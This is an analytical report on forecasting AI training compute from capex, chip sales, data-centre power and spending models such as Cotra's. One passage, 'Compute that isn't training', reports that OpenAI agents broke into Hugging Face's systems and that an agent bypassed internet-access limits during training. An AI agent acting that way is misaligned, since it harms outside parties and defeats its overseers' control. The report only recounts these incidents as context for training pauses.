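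Microsoft gave enough detail to separate growth in its purchases from price rises. ServerNews' *Microsoft сообщила о росте капзатрат до $190 млрд* (2026) puts the spending growth implied by the April plan at 61%. Without the $25 billion in price rises, spending would have been $165 billion and growth 40%. The price rises therefore made Microsoft's purchases about 15% more expensive on average (190 / 165 = 1.15).

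The October forecast needs to be corrected for the lease change and for prices. The lease change removed $15 billion from the 2026 figure and left the 2025 figure unchanged. The price correction assumes that the 15% from April still applies.

| | 2026 capex | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October forecast | $170 billion | 44% |
| With the lease change reversed | $185 billion | 57% |
| At prices before the rise | $161 billion | 36% |

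The two corrections happen to offset each other, leaving a result not far from the reported growth. A forecaster who made only one of them would be further off than with neither, or about as far off, depending on which one it was. The result is also uncertain because Hood didn't say which date's prices she was comparing with. If she meant the prices Microsoft expected when it drew up its budget, rather than those it paid in 2025, then 36% is not quite growth at 2025 prices.

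Hardware prices rose by more than 15%, because the $25 billion went on components, while the cost of land and buildings presumably changed much less. In April, about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex went to short-lived assets. At that share, hardware accounted for $127 billion of the $190 billion and would have cost $102 billion before the price rises, an increase of about 25%. If the same increase applies to the September quarter, Microsoft's purchases of short-lived assets grew by about 56% in a year after adjusting for prices, compared with 94% in dollar terms.

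Even capex at constant prices is not a measure of compute, since newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Suppose a company spends 1.36 times as much at constant prices, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute, which is Epoch AI's trend for AI chips since 2023. The flow of new compute then doubles. If the company's reported spending grew by 57% and a forecaster didn't correct it for prices, the same calculation would give 2.3 times. (Epoch AI's trend may already include some price changes, in which case the correction is too large.)

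Epoch AI reports that the price of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI work, also rose by about 30% in 2026. At these prices, a developer that doubled its spending on rented GPUs would get only 1.54 times as much chip time. Developers already on long fixed-price contracts would not pay the higher price until they renewed or needed more capacity.

Higher rents also slow the growth of price-performance. If newer chips would otherwise have given developers 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, a 30% rise in rents reduces that to 1.15 times. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast leaves this out, and the error can be large over a year or two. But one year of rising rents doesn't refute the long-run trend that the forecast extends, and rents could fall again once more chips arrive.

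Li said that Meta expected to improve its "compute cost efficiency by more than 10-fold" over the next year. A gain like this would mostly have to come from better software and smaller or cheaper models, since no trend in chip prices is nearly that fast. It therefore belongs in the algorithmic part of effective compute, and adding it to price-performance as well would count it twice.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

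OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their bills appear as revenue in the accounts of cloud companies. These bills are closer than capex to the spending term in the identity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. The four hyperscalers spent $245 billion on capex that year. The gap shows that much of their capex served other purposes and customers, although annual bills and capex are not shares of one total.

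OpenAI's plans are much larger. Press reports first put its planned compute spending up to 2030 at about $600 billion, then at $750 billion, and most recently at $856 billion, 43% more than the first figure.

A forecaster needs a starting point to estimate growth from a cumulative total. Suppose all the figures cover 2026 to 2030, spending grows by the same percentage each year, and OpenAI spends $40 billion in 2026 (an illustrative figure). A total of $600 billion then requires growth of 57% a year, with spending reaching $243 billion in 2030. A total of $856 billion requires growth of 77% a year, with spending reaching $396 billion in 2030. The revision therefore raises the total by 43% but raises 2030 spending by 63%, and spending in that final year matters most for the size of training runs around 2030.

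The increase may not buy much extra compute. If rents stayed 30% higher throughout and OpenAI had to pay them on all its compute, the compute in the $600 billion plan would cost $780 billion, leaving only $76 billion to buy more. This is an extreme case, because OpenAI has long contracts and can build or finance some data centres itself. But a forecaster who scales up OpenAI's compute by 43% assumes the opposite extreme, that prices had no effect on the plan.

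Whitfill and colleagues based the compute slowdown in their forecast on an earlier version of OpenAI's projections. A larger total in the newer plans could mean that the slowdown comes later, or that spending is higher at first and slows just as soon, but the total alone doesn't show which.

Contracts are firmer evidence than plans. By the end of September, Microsoft's commercial customers had committed to $677 billion of future purchases, 73% more than a year earlier. Microsoft expects to record about 30% of this, roughly $200 billion, as revenue within twelve months. The total includes Office subscriptions and other software as well as compute, but in January 2026, when it was $625 billion, Microsoft said that about 45% of it (about $280 billion) came from OpenAI. Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure.

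Microsoft can build for OpenAI because OpenAI has promised in these contracts to pay, and OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows quickly or investors keep funding it. If OpenAI could not pay in full, part of Microsoft's order book would be worth less than the amount reported in its accounts.

### How the companies pay for it

For years, hyperscalers paid for their data centres with cash from their operations, but in 2026 three of the four spent more on them than their operations generated.

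| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 122% |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 125% |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 106% |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | $58 billion | $39.4 billion | 68% |

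(Microsoft's capex here is its cash payments, without finance leases. Including the leases raises the share to 81%.)

A single quarter's figures can be misleading. A $5.2 billion European fine lowered Alphabet's cash flow. Even without that payment, capex would have been 108% of cash flow, compared with about 50% a year earlier.

Amazon's capex rose from $115.9 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $210.7 billion in the following twelve months, a factor of 1.82. Operating cash flow grew by a factor of 1.29, and the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rose from 89% to 125%, a factor of 1.41. In logs, the rising ratio accounts for 58% of the growth in capex. If Amazon held the ratio at 125%, its capex could grow only as fast as its cash flow, or 29% a year at the latest rate. To keep capex growing by 82% a year with cash flow growing at that rate, Amazon would have to spend 176%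 of its cash flow on capex in the next year and 249% in the year after.

Anyone who extends recent capex growth by five years therefore assumes that operating cash flow will grow much faster or that outsiders will supply most of the money. Cash flow growth may well speed up, since revenue at Amazon Web Services grew by 39% and Jassy projected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but Amazon's other businesses are growing much more slowly.

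The companies have several ways to cover the gap. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the September quarter, and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a gap the size of the latest one, $9.1 billion, every quarter for seven years. Meta had $82.5 billion, and has created a new class of non-voting shares that would let it raise money without weakening its founder's control. It also has to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle claims by US states over harm to teenagers. Microsoft has the most room, since it expects its cash flow to cover its capex throughout fiscal 2027 and, according to AlphaSense's summary, had not yet raised money in the debt markets.

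Investors are less willing to fund AI spending than they were. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its results, their largest one-day fall ever, and Amazon's also fell. Weaker advertising growth contributed to both falls, so they don't reflect only investors' view of AI spending. Higher interest rates have also raised doubts about the smaller cloud companies, which depend more on borrowing. If lenders became less willing to lend to them, Microsoft's deliveries could be delayed again, even though Microsoft has plenty of cash.

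Capex guidance for later years seems easy to withdraw if demand weakens. Hood told analysts in July that Microsoft could slow its purchases of servers, its largest cost, and delay or stagger construction. The $329.1 billion of leases that have not started and orders already placed with chip makers are much harder to escape. A sudden loss of confidence would therefore probably reduce spending on chips first, while buildings already under contract kept opening.

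Oracle, another large cloud company and a supplier to OpenAI, has said its capex will peak and then fall. Its compute stock would still grow after the peak, though more slowly, as long as it added more chips than it retired.

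## Counts of chips, data centres and power

Forecasters who estimate compute from capital spending have to correct for prices, leases and delivery dates. Counting the hardware avoids most of these corrections. Researchers estimate how many chips the makers have sold, track data centres through satellite images and building permits, and infer the number of chips from the electric power that developers report.

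### From chip sales to H100e

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has shipped, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue, according to the *Methodology* for its chip-sales database. Nvidia earned $111 billion from AI chips and related hardware from February to October 2025. Epoch AI uses managers' comments to investors to split each quarter's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its average price, such as $22,000–30,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2025. Its estimates for Google's TPUs start from what Google pays Broadcom, which manages TPU production, and its estimates for Huawei's chips rely on outside analysts.

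To put different chips in one unit, Epoch AI compares their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, where an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. (The H100's 8-bit speed is about twice the 16-bit speed used earlier to calculate FLOP. Most chips have a similar ratio, so the choice of format seldom changes the count.)

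Epoch AI's method can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, the net difference is roughly 0.9 million H100e, which is small beside the 13 million or more that Nvidia had sold by the end of the year. Estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are much less certain.

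Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total AI chip sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). About 16 million of these were in use if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. Evidence on the lag is limited. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year, but overheating racks delayed many Blackwell systems for months in early 2025.

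Assuming the same delay between sale and operation for every chip also tends to understate how many are running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If sales to date rose from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e over that year, 11.1 million would be running, but assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give 6.7 million.

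The count doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little so far. The stock tripled in 2025, and buyers added 2.7 times as much compute as in 2024, so chips sold before 2024 made up less than a tenth of total compute at the end of 2025.

They also imply that the tripling won't last unless sales speed up. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, their average rate since 2024, the stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales are slowing further, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not appeared in Nvidia's reported sales by July 2026. Google's purchases suggest the opposite, since Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e in July–September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

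### How much compute a dollar buys

Epoch AI used the same sales data to estimate the trend in price-performance. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow 7.3-fold over five years, with a range of 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold across the interval.

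Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell. Between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025, spending on chips grew by 56% and performance per dollar by 80%, so buyers got 2.8 times as much compute as a year earlier. At the average rate of improvement, the same spending would have bought only 2.3 times as much. A forecaster who treats the growth of chip sales in 2025 as normal is therefore assuming that buyers will move to a new chip generation every year.

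These prices cover only the chips, not servers, networking or buildings. They mix market prices for Nvidia's chips with the lower prices that Google and Amazon pay to have their own chips made, so a shift towards TPUs would raise the measured trend even if no outside buyer got a better deal. The series ends in 2025, before the price rises that pushed up capex and rents in 2026.

### Clusters and the largest sites

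Data on individual supercomputers show how much compute a developer can bring together in one place, which chip sales don't. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time it started up. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but estimating the trend in leading systems depends on finding the few largest, which are hard to hide.

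More recent growth looks faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Doubling every nine months would give about 100-fold growth over five years, while doubling every seven months would give about 380-fold. The faster trend is based on less than two years of data and nine new records, so it is weak support for a five-year forecast.

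Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements to work out when parts of each site opened and how much power they can supply. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100e in late 2025. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

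Record power capacity has doubled every ten months, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, which is slower than the growth in record compute. Dividing the growth rate of compute by that of power suggests that compute per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4 times a year. A forecast that assumes compute grows only as fast as power will therefore be too low.

The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It is presumably the site that *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100e, since Epoch AI had estimated about 1.1 million for it in mid-2026 and expected 1.8 million by early 2027. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, and doubling that every seven months would give 1.3 million by November 2026.

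Running at 40% of peak for 100 days, 1.5 million H100e could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating the fivefold trend in training compute gives the same figure for the largest run by December 2026. The hardware for such a run therefore exists, but several developers share Colossus 2, and perhaps none of them could use all of it.

Plans for later sites fall short of the seven-month doubling trend. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. Continuing the trend from 1.5 million in November 2026 would give about 6 million by then. Developers may still enlarge their plans or announce new ones, but they don't have much time left to build.

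### OpenAI's power disclosure

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into H100 equivalents (H100e).

| End of year | Power | Compute | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640 |
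| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 920 |

The conversion from power to H100 equivalents (H100e) depends on which chips OpenAI rents. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, the main Blackwell product in early 2025, draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW could therefore run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, allowing for the lag before chips operate, and that older chips stayed in use because OpenAI rents them on long contracts. Its resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

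The estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity depends heavily on whether its power figures cover the computing equipment alone or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. Under the second, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It divided OpenAI's estimated rate of spending at the end of each year by the hourly price of a chip. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the figure from power. A simpler calculation assumes that the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. The average is then 900,000, and the 2025 bill works out at about $2.07 per H100e-hour, near the $1.95 that Epoch AI assumes Anthropic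 paid in 2024.

The two methods agree less well on growth. For the end of 2024, the cloud bill implies 506,000 H100e and the power model implies 384,000, though the intervals overlap. This difference means that OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 according to the power estimates, but only 3.2 according to the spending estimates. Epoch AI trusts the power estimates more because converting a year's spending into the number of chips on one date requires more assumptions.

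Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because a reported 0.2 GW could be from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Power could therefore have grown by a factor of 2.2–4.3 in 2024. Over the two years together, the range narrows to a factor of 2.7–3.6 a year.

### Who uses the world's compute

At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from such companies, so ownership is a poor guide to who can train large models. The estimates below cover the compute each developer used for research, training and running its models.

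| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation if the lag was one quarter. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, advertising and recommendation systems, and AI for other fields such as biology.

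The figures for Google and Meta involve a lot of guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's own models for business customers, and the other half also supports search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind has 46% of Google's compute, with an interval of 32–67%. Its estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, as could an error in the memo.

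### The headroom argument

Headroom is the growth left to leading developers from taking a larger share of the world's compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could use it up within a few years. Suppose they hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. After t years, their share is:

20% × (4/3)^t

The two developers' share of the world's compute reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. After 5.6 years it would pass 100%, which is impossible. From a share of 80%, another quadrupling would take the developers to 3.2 times the world's previous total, while the world's stock would only triple. Either the developers' growth falls towards the world's rate, or their demand makes the world's compute grow faster.

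Speeding up growth in the world's stock of AI compute would be very expensive. For the stock to keep quadrupling every year, annual purchases would eventually have to quadruple every year too. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, spending would have to grow 2.7 times a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, AI capex would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's annual output and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy. Limits on chip factories could hold back growth even if the money were available.

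The practical ceiling on OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute is also below 100%. Other companies have tied up much of that compute in long contracts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to rent it.

Developers can still rent capacity that others are using. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. This raised Anthropic's compute without increasing the world's total. Such capacity may be expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e from October 2026, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, which is roughly three times the going rate for long contracts in August 2025.

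How soon the headroom runs out depends on the starting share and the gap between the two growth rates. The starting share is 13% using the low ends of the intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic and a world stock of 16 million H100e, and 33% using the high ends and a stock of 12 million. The table shows how many years the share would take to reach 80%.

| Yearly growth: the two developers / the world | From 13% | From 20% | From 33% |
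|---|---|---|---|
| 4× / 3× | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 4× / 2.5× | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 3.2× / 3× | 28 | 21 | 14 |

The growth gap can shift the date when the headroom runs out by decades, compared with a few years for the starting share, and it is much harder to measure. If OpenAI's cloud bills give the better estimate of its growth in 2025, and Anthropic grew at the same rate, the headroom would last until the 2040s. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year and the developers keep growing fourfold, it would be nearly gone by the end of 2028.

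Two years of data are too few to distinguish growth of 4 times a year from growth of 3 times. The difference is 0.29 in natural logs. If the developers' share moves as a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.3, as in the earlier example, two years of data measure its drift only to within about 0.21. Anthropic's record is weaker evidence than it seems, because its estimated 5.7-fold growth in compute in 2025 compares a 2024 figure based on spending with a 2025 figure based on power. Its cloud bill grew only 2.7 times.

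Evidence from 2026 makes a real gap more likely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in testimony cited by Epoch AI that the company expects its compute bill to roughly triple this year, to $50 billion. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter alone, close to its bill for all of 2025. Hyperscaler capex is growing much more slowly. A forecast that the two developers' share will rise is therefore fairly safe, but a forecast of when the headroom will run out should give a range of at least several years.

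Progress wouldn't stop if spending ran out of room to grow. The stock of compute would keep growing even with flat spending, and developers could still train new models on the compute they had. But extending the fourfold growth of OpenAI's fleet into the 2030s requires assuming either that spending takes a steadily rising share of world output or that the world economy becomes much larger, and forecasters should specify which.

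### Compute that isn't training

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to run models for users and the other half for experiments and training runs. A developer can also choose not to train on the chips it has.

OpenAI delayed training twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

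The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent bypassed limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It does not seem to have announced an end to the pause. The later appearance of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests at least some work has resumed, but OpenAI may have done most of that model's training before September.

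In the spending identity, a pause lowers the share of compute that goes to training and leaves spending and price-performance unchanged. Short pauses have little effect on a forecast. A fleet that quadruples every year grows by about 5% in two weeks, so a run of fixed length that starts two weeks late could be 5% larger. If OpenAI lost three months and everything afterwards also happened three months late, its largest run at any given date would be about 30% below the trend.

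## Models that set the growth rate from outside

The simplest compute projections need a starting budget for the largest training run, a growth rate for that budget and a ceiling that it can't pass. If the ceiling is sharp, spending after t years is the smaller of these two quantities:

S₀ × gᵗ and c × Y₀ × yᵗ

S₀ is the starting budget, and g is the factor by which it grows each year. The ceiling is a share c of economic output, which starts at Y₀ and grows by a factor of y each year. Multiplying spending by price-performance gives the FLOP of the run. Setting the two quantities equal gives the number of years until the ceiling binds:

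t* = ln(c × Y₀ / S₀) / (ln g − ln y)

All of these terms are exogenous.

### Cotra's spending path

Cotra's 2020 forecast assumes a growth rate for spending. It is often called the biological anchors model because it estimates the compute needed for a transformative system by comparison with brains and evolution. The projection starts in 2025, when the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2020 dollars. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years.

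In Cotra's forecast, spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so price-performance grows 1.32-fold a year. Training compute therefore grows 1.87-fold a year and doubles about every 13 months. The starting point, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is close to the estimate for Grok 4 in 2025, but the annual growth factor is less than half the 4.17 that Epoch AI measured for past runs. Over five years, training compute grows about 23-fold at Cotra's rate and about 1,260-fold at the measured rate.

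Cotra expected spending to grow fast before 2025. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million when she wrote. To reach $1 billion in five years, spending would have to grow about 4 times a year. In her model, spending therefore catches up rapidly and then rises much more slowly, and the date of the change is an assumption.

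She based the 1% ceiling on earlier megaprojects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for four years, and she expected AI to be worth more, economically and strategically. Carey had used the same ceiling in 2018, and estimated that growth in spending on the largest runs would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

If US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, it reaches $24.3 trillion in 2025, and the ceiling is then $243 billion. Spending starts a factor of 243 below it, so:

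t* = ln 243 / (0.347 − 0.030) ≈ 17.3 years

The ceiling binds in 2042, when the largest run costs about $406 billion. From then on, spending can grow only as fast as GDP, and training compute grows 1.36 times a year. (Cotra's curves bend gradually towards their limits, so in her model growth slows earlier than this.)

The comparison with megaprojects is better evidence for a high peak in spending than for decades of spending at that level. Apollo's spending fell after a few years, while the model allows developers to spend 1% of GDP on a single run until 2100. This ceiling covers only the final training run, so it isn't shown to be too low by the four hyperscalers' 2026 capex, which already exceeds 1% of US GDP but pays for many runs, experiments and services to customers.

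Cotra also capped the improvement in price-performance at about six orders of magnitude by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. To check her assumption that the price would halve every 2.5 years, she listed possible sources of improvement over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and 2 each from spreading research costs over longer production runs, using each chip for longer, and economies of scale. These multiply to 144, compared with the 256 implied by her assumption. She acknowledged that the price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

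### Which input matters when

The table reworks Cotra's example with a sharp ceiling. Spending grows either at her rate or at the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues estimated for frontier runs, and the ceiling is either hers or a tenth as high. Price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.32 a year in every row.

| Spending growth per year | Ceiling (share of GDP) | Ceiling binds | FLOP in 2030 | FLOP in 2035 | FLOP in 2040 | FLOP in 2050 |
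|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 1% | 2042 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10³² |
| 1.41× | 0.1% | 2035 | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 9.7 × 10²⁹ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |
| 2.4× | 1% | 2031 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.1 × 10³⁰ | 9.7 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10³² |
| 2.4× | 0.1% | 2028 | 4.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ | 9.7 × 10²⁹ | 2.1 × 10³¹ |

In 2030 the growth rate matters more than the ceiling. With the 1% ceiling, the faster rate makes the largest run 14 times bigger. Lowering the ceiling has no effect at Cotra's rate and makes the run 2.8 times smaller at the faster rate. By 2050 spending has reached the ceiling in every row, so the growth rate has no effect, and a ceiling ten times lower makes the run ten times smaller.

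The faster spending grows, the sooner it reaches the ceiling and the less a higher ceiling delays that date. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the date by 7.3 years if spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, but by only 2.7 years if it grows by a factor of 2.4. A forecaster who is confident in fast growth therefore needs a good estimate of the ceiling for any forecast beyond the early 2030s.

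Over longer periods, the price-performance assumption, which Cotra considered her weakest, matters more than either. If price-performance improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate for AI chips, the largest run in 2050 would be 21 times bigger than in the table. Raising the ceiling tenfold would have a smaller effect.

### Ranges instead of single values

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from how language models improve with scale. Cotra's spending inputs are single numbers, but this model uses probability distributions for the growth rate and ceiling of spending. Each simulation draws one value of each and holds both fixed throughout.

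The largest training run in 2023 costs $61 million. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this buys 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Spending then grows by 146–246% a year (80% interval), which multiplies it by about 2.5 to 3.5 each year. The ceiling on spending is 0.0137–1.46% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. With world product at $117 trillion, the ceiling ranges from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion. The median is of the same order of magnitude as Cotra's ceiling, but the interval spans a factor of more than 100.

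The model replaces the sharp ceiling with a soft one:

investment = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

S is what investment would be without a ceiling, and L is the ceiling. When S is a tenth of L, investment is still 95% of S. When S equals L, investment is 63% of the ceiling, and when S is three times L, it is 95% of the ceiling. If S triples every year, it takes about three years to go from a tenth of L to three times L.

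At a mid-range growth rate, spending S reaches the median ceiling around 2030. If the growth rate and the ceiling vary within their 80% intervals, S reaches the ceiling between about 2028 and 2035. In most simulations, the growth rate therefore affects compute mainly before the mid-2030s, and most of the spread in spending after that comes from uncertainty about the ceiling.

Until October 2023, Epoch AI used a much lower growth rate of 34–91% a year, taken from the trend for the very largest runs. It then switched to the trend for all significant runs, which it judged a sounder guide. The change moves the date at which S reaches the median ceiling from about 2040 to about 2030. Cottier and colleagues' later estimate for frontier runs, growth of 2.4 times a year (an increase of 140%), is above the old interval and just below the new one. Epoch AI also quotes a historical range of 25.9–151.3%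 for 2015–2022, but the model no longer uses it as an input.

The model's appendix still lists the old distribution, with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix alone will get a much slower path than the one in the main text.

Drawing the growth rate and the ceiling separately also has a drawback, because successful AI products would probably raise both and disappointing ones would lower both. In the model, a simulation with fast growth is no less likely to have a low ceiling than a high one. Epoch AI warns that extrapolative models can give too much probability to very long timelines. This one puts the chance of transformative AI arriving at 85% by 2050, rising only to 91% by 2100.

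### Three scenarios for the largest cluster

A forecast can also show uncertainty by laying out a few complete paths. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three, defined partly by the purchase cost of the hardware for the largest training run. In each path, that cost starts at about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025.

| Scenario | Hardware cost in 2030 | Average growth needed from $3 billion | After 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
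|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6× a year | plateau | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3× a year | 20% a year | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2× a year | 30% a year | 2027 |

(The growth column assumes five years of steady growth.)

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, and investment levels off after developers finish the clusters they are already building. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade, and developers build unusually fast. Cotra's path reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2030, later than even the conservative scenario does.

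These amounts are purchase prices, so they aren't comparable with Cotra's cost of a run. In Epoch AI's median projection, training runs last 100 days in 2025 and lengthen by about 13% a year, to about half a year in 2030. By the depreciation method of Cottier and colleagues, using $200 billion of hardware for half a year costs about $32 billion. Epoch AI's conservative scenario comes to about $5 billion, which is close to Cotra's best guess for 2030 of $5.7 billion in 2020 dollars, though the two are not close in FLOP.

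The median scenario is supposed to continue past trends, with investment growing about 3x a year and training compute 4.6x, but it already includes a slowdown. At 3x a year, investment would grow from $3 billion to about $730 billion after five years, nearer to the aggressive scenario than to the median scenario's $200 billion. Reaching $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3x a year. With the assumed gains in price-performance (1.3x a year) and run length, training compute would then grow about 3.4x a year, well below 4.6x.

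Part of this slowdown came from a check on electricity. Epoch AI added up the power needed for all the training runs in its first drafts and found it too high for 2030, so it cut the median investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion. After the cuts, training in the median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected all AI to use. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts and up to $13 trillion of hardware, more than 10% of the world's annual output. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

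Plans for large data centres allow an early test of these scenarios. Epoch AI priced an H100 at $24,000–48,000 in 2023, including servers and networking, and assumed that price-performance would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year. On these assumptions, the hardware for Meta's Hyperion, planned to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, would cost about $27–55 billion. With steady growth, the median scenario would reach $37 billion by then and the aggressive one $98 billion. Hyperion is therefore consistent with the median scenario and with the conservative one, which plateaus at $30 billion, but falls far below the aggressive one. Higher component prices since 2026 may make Hyperion more expensive than this estimate.

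### A slowdown set by the calendar

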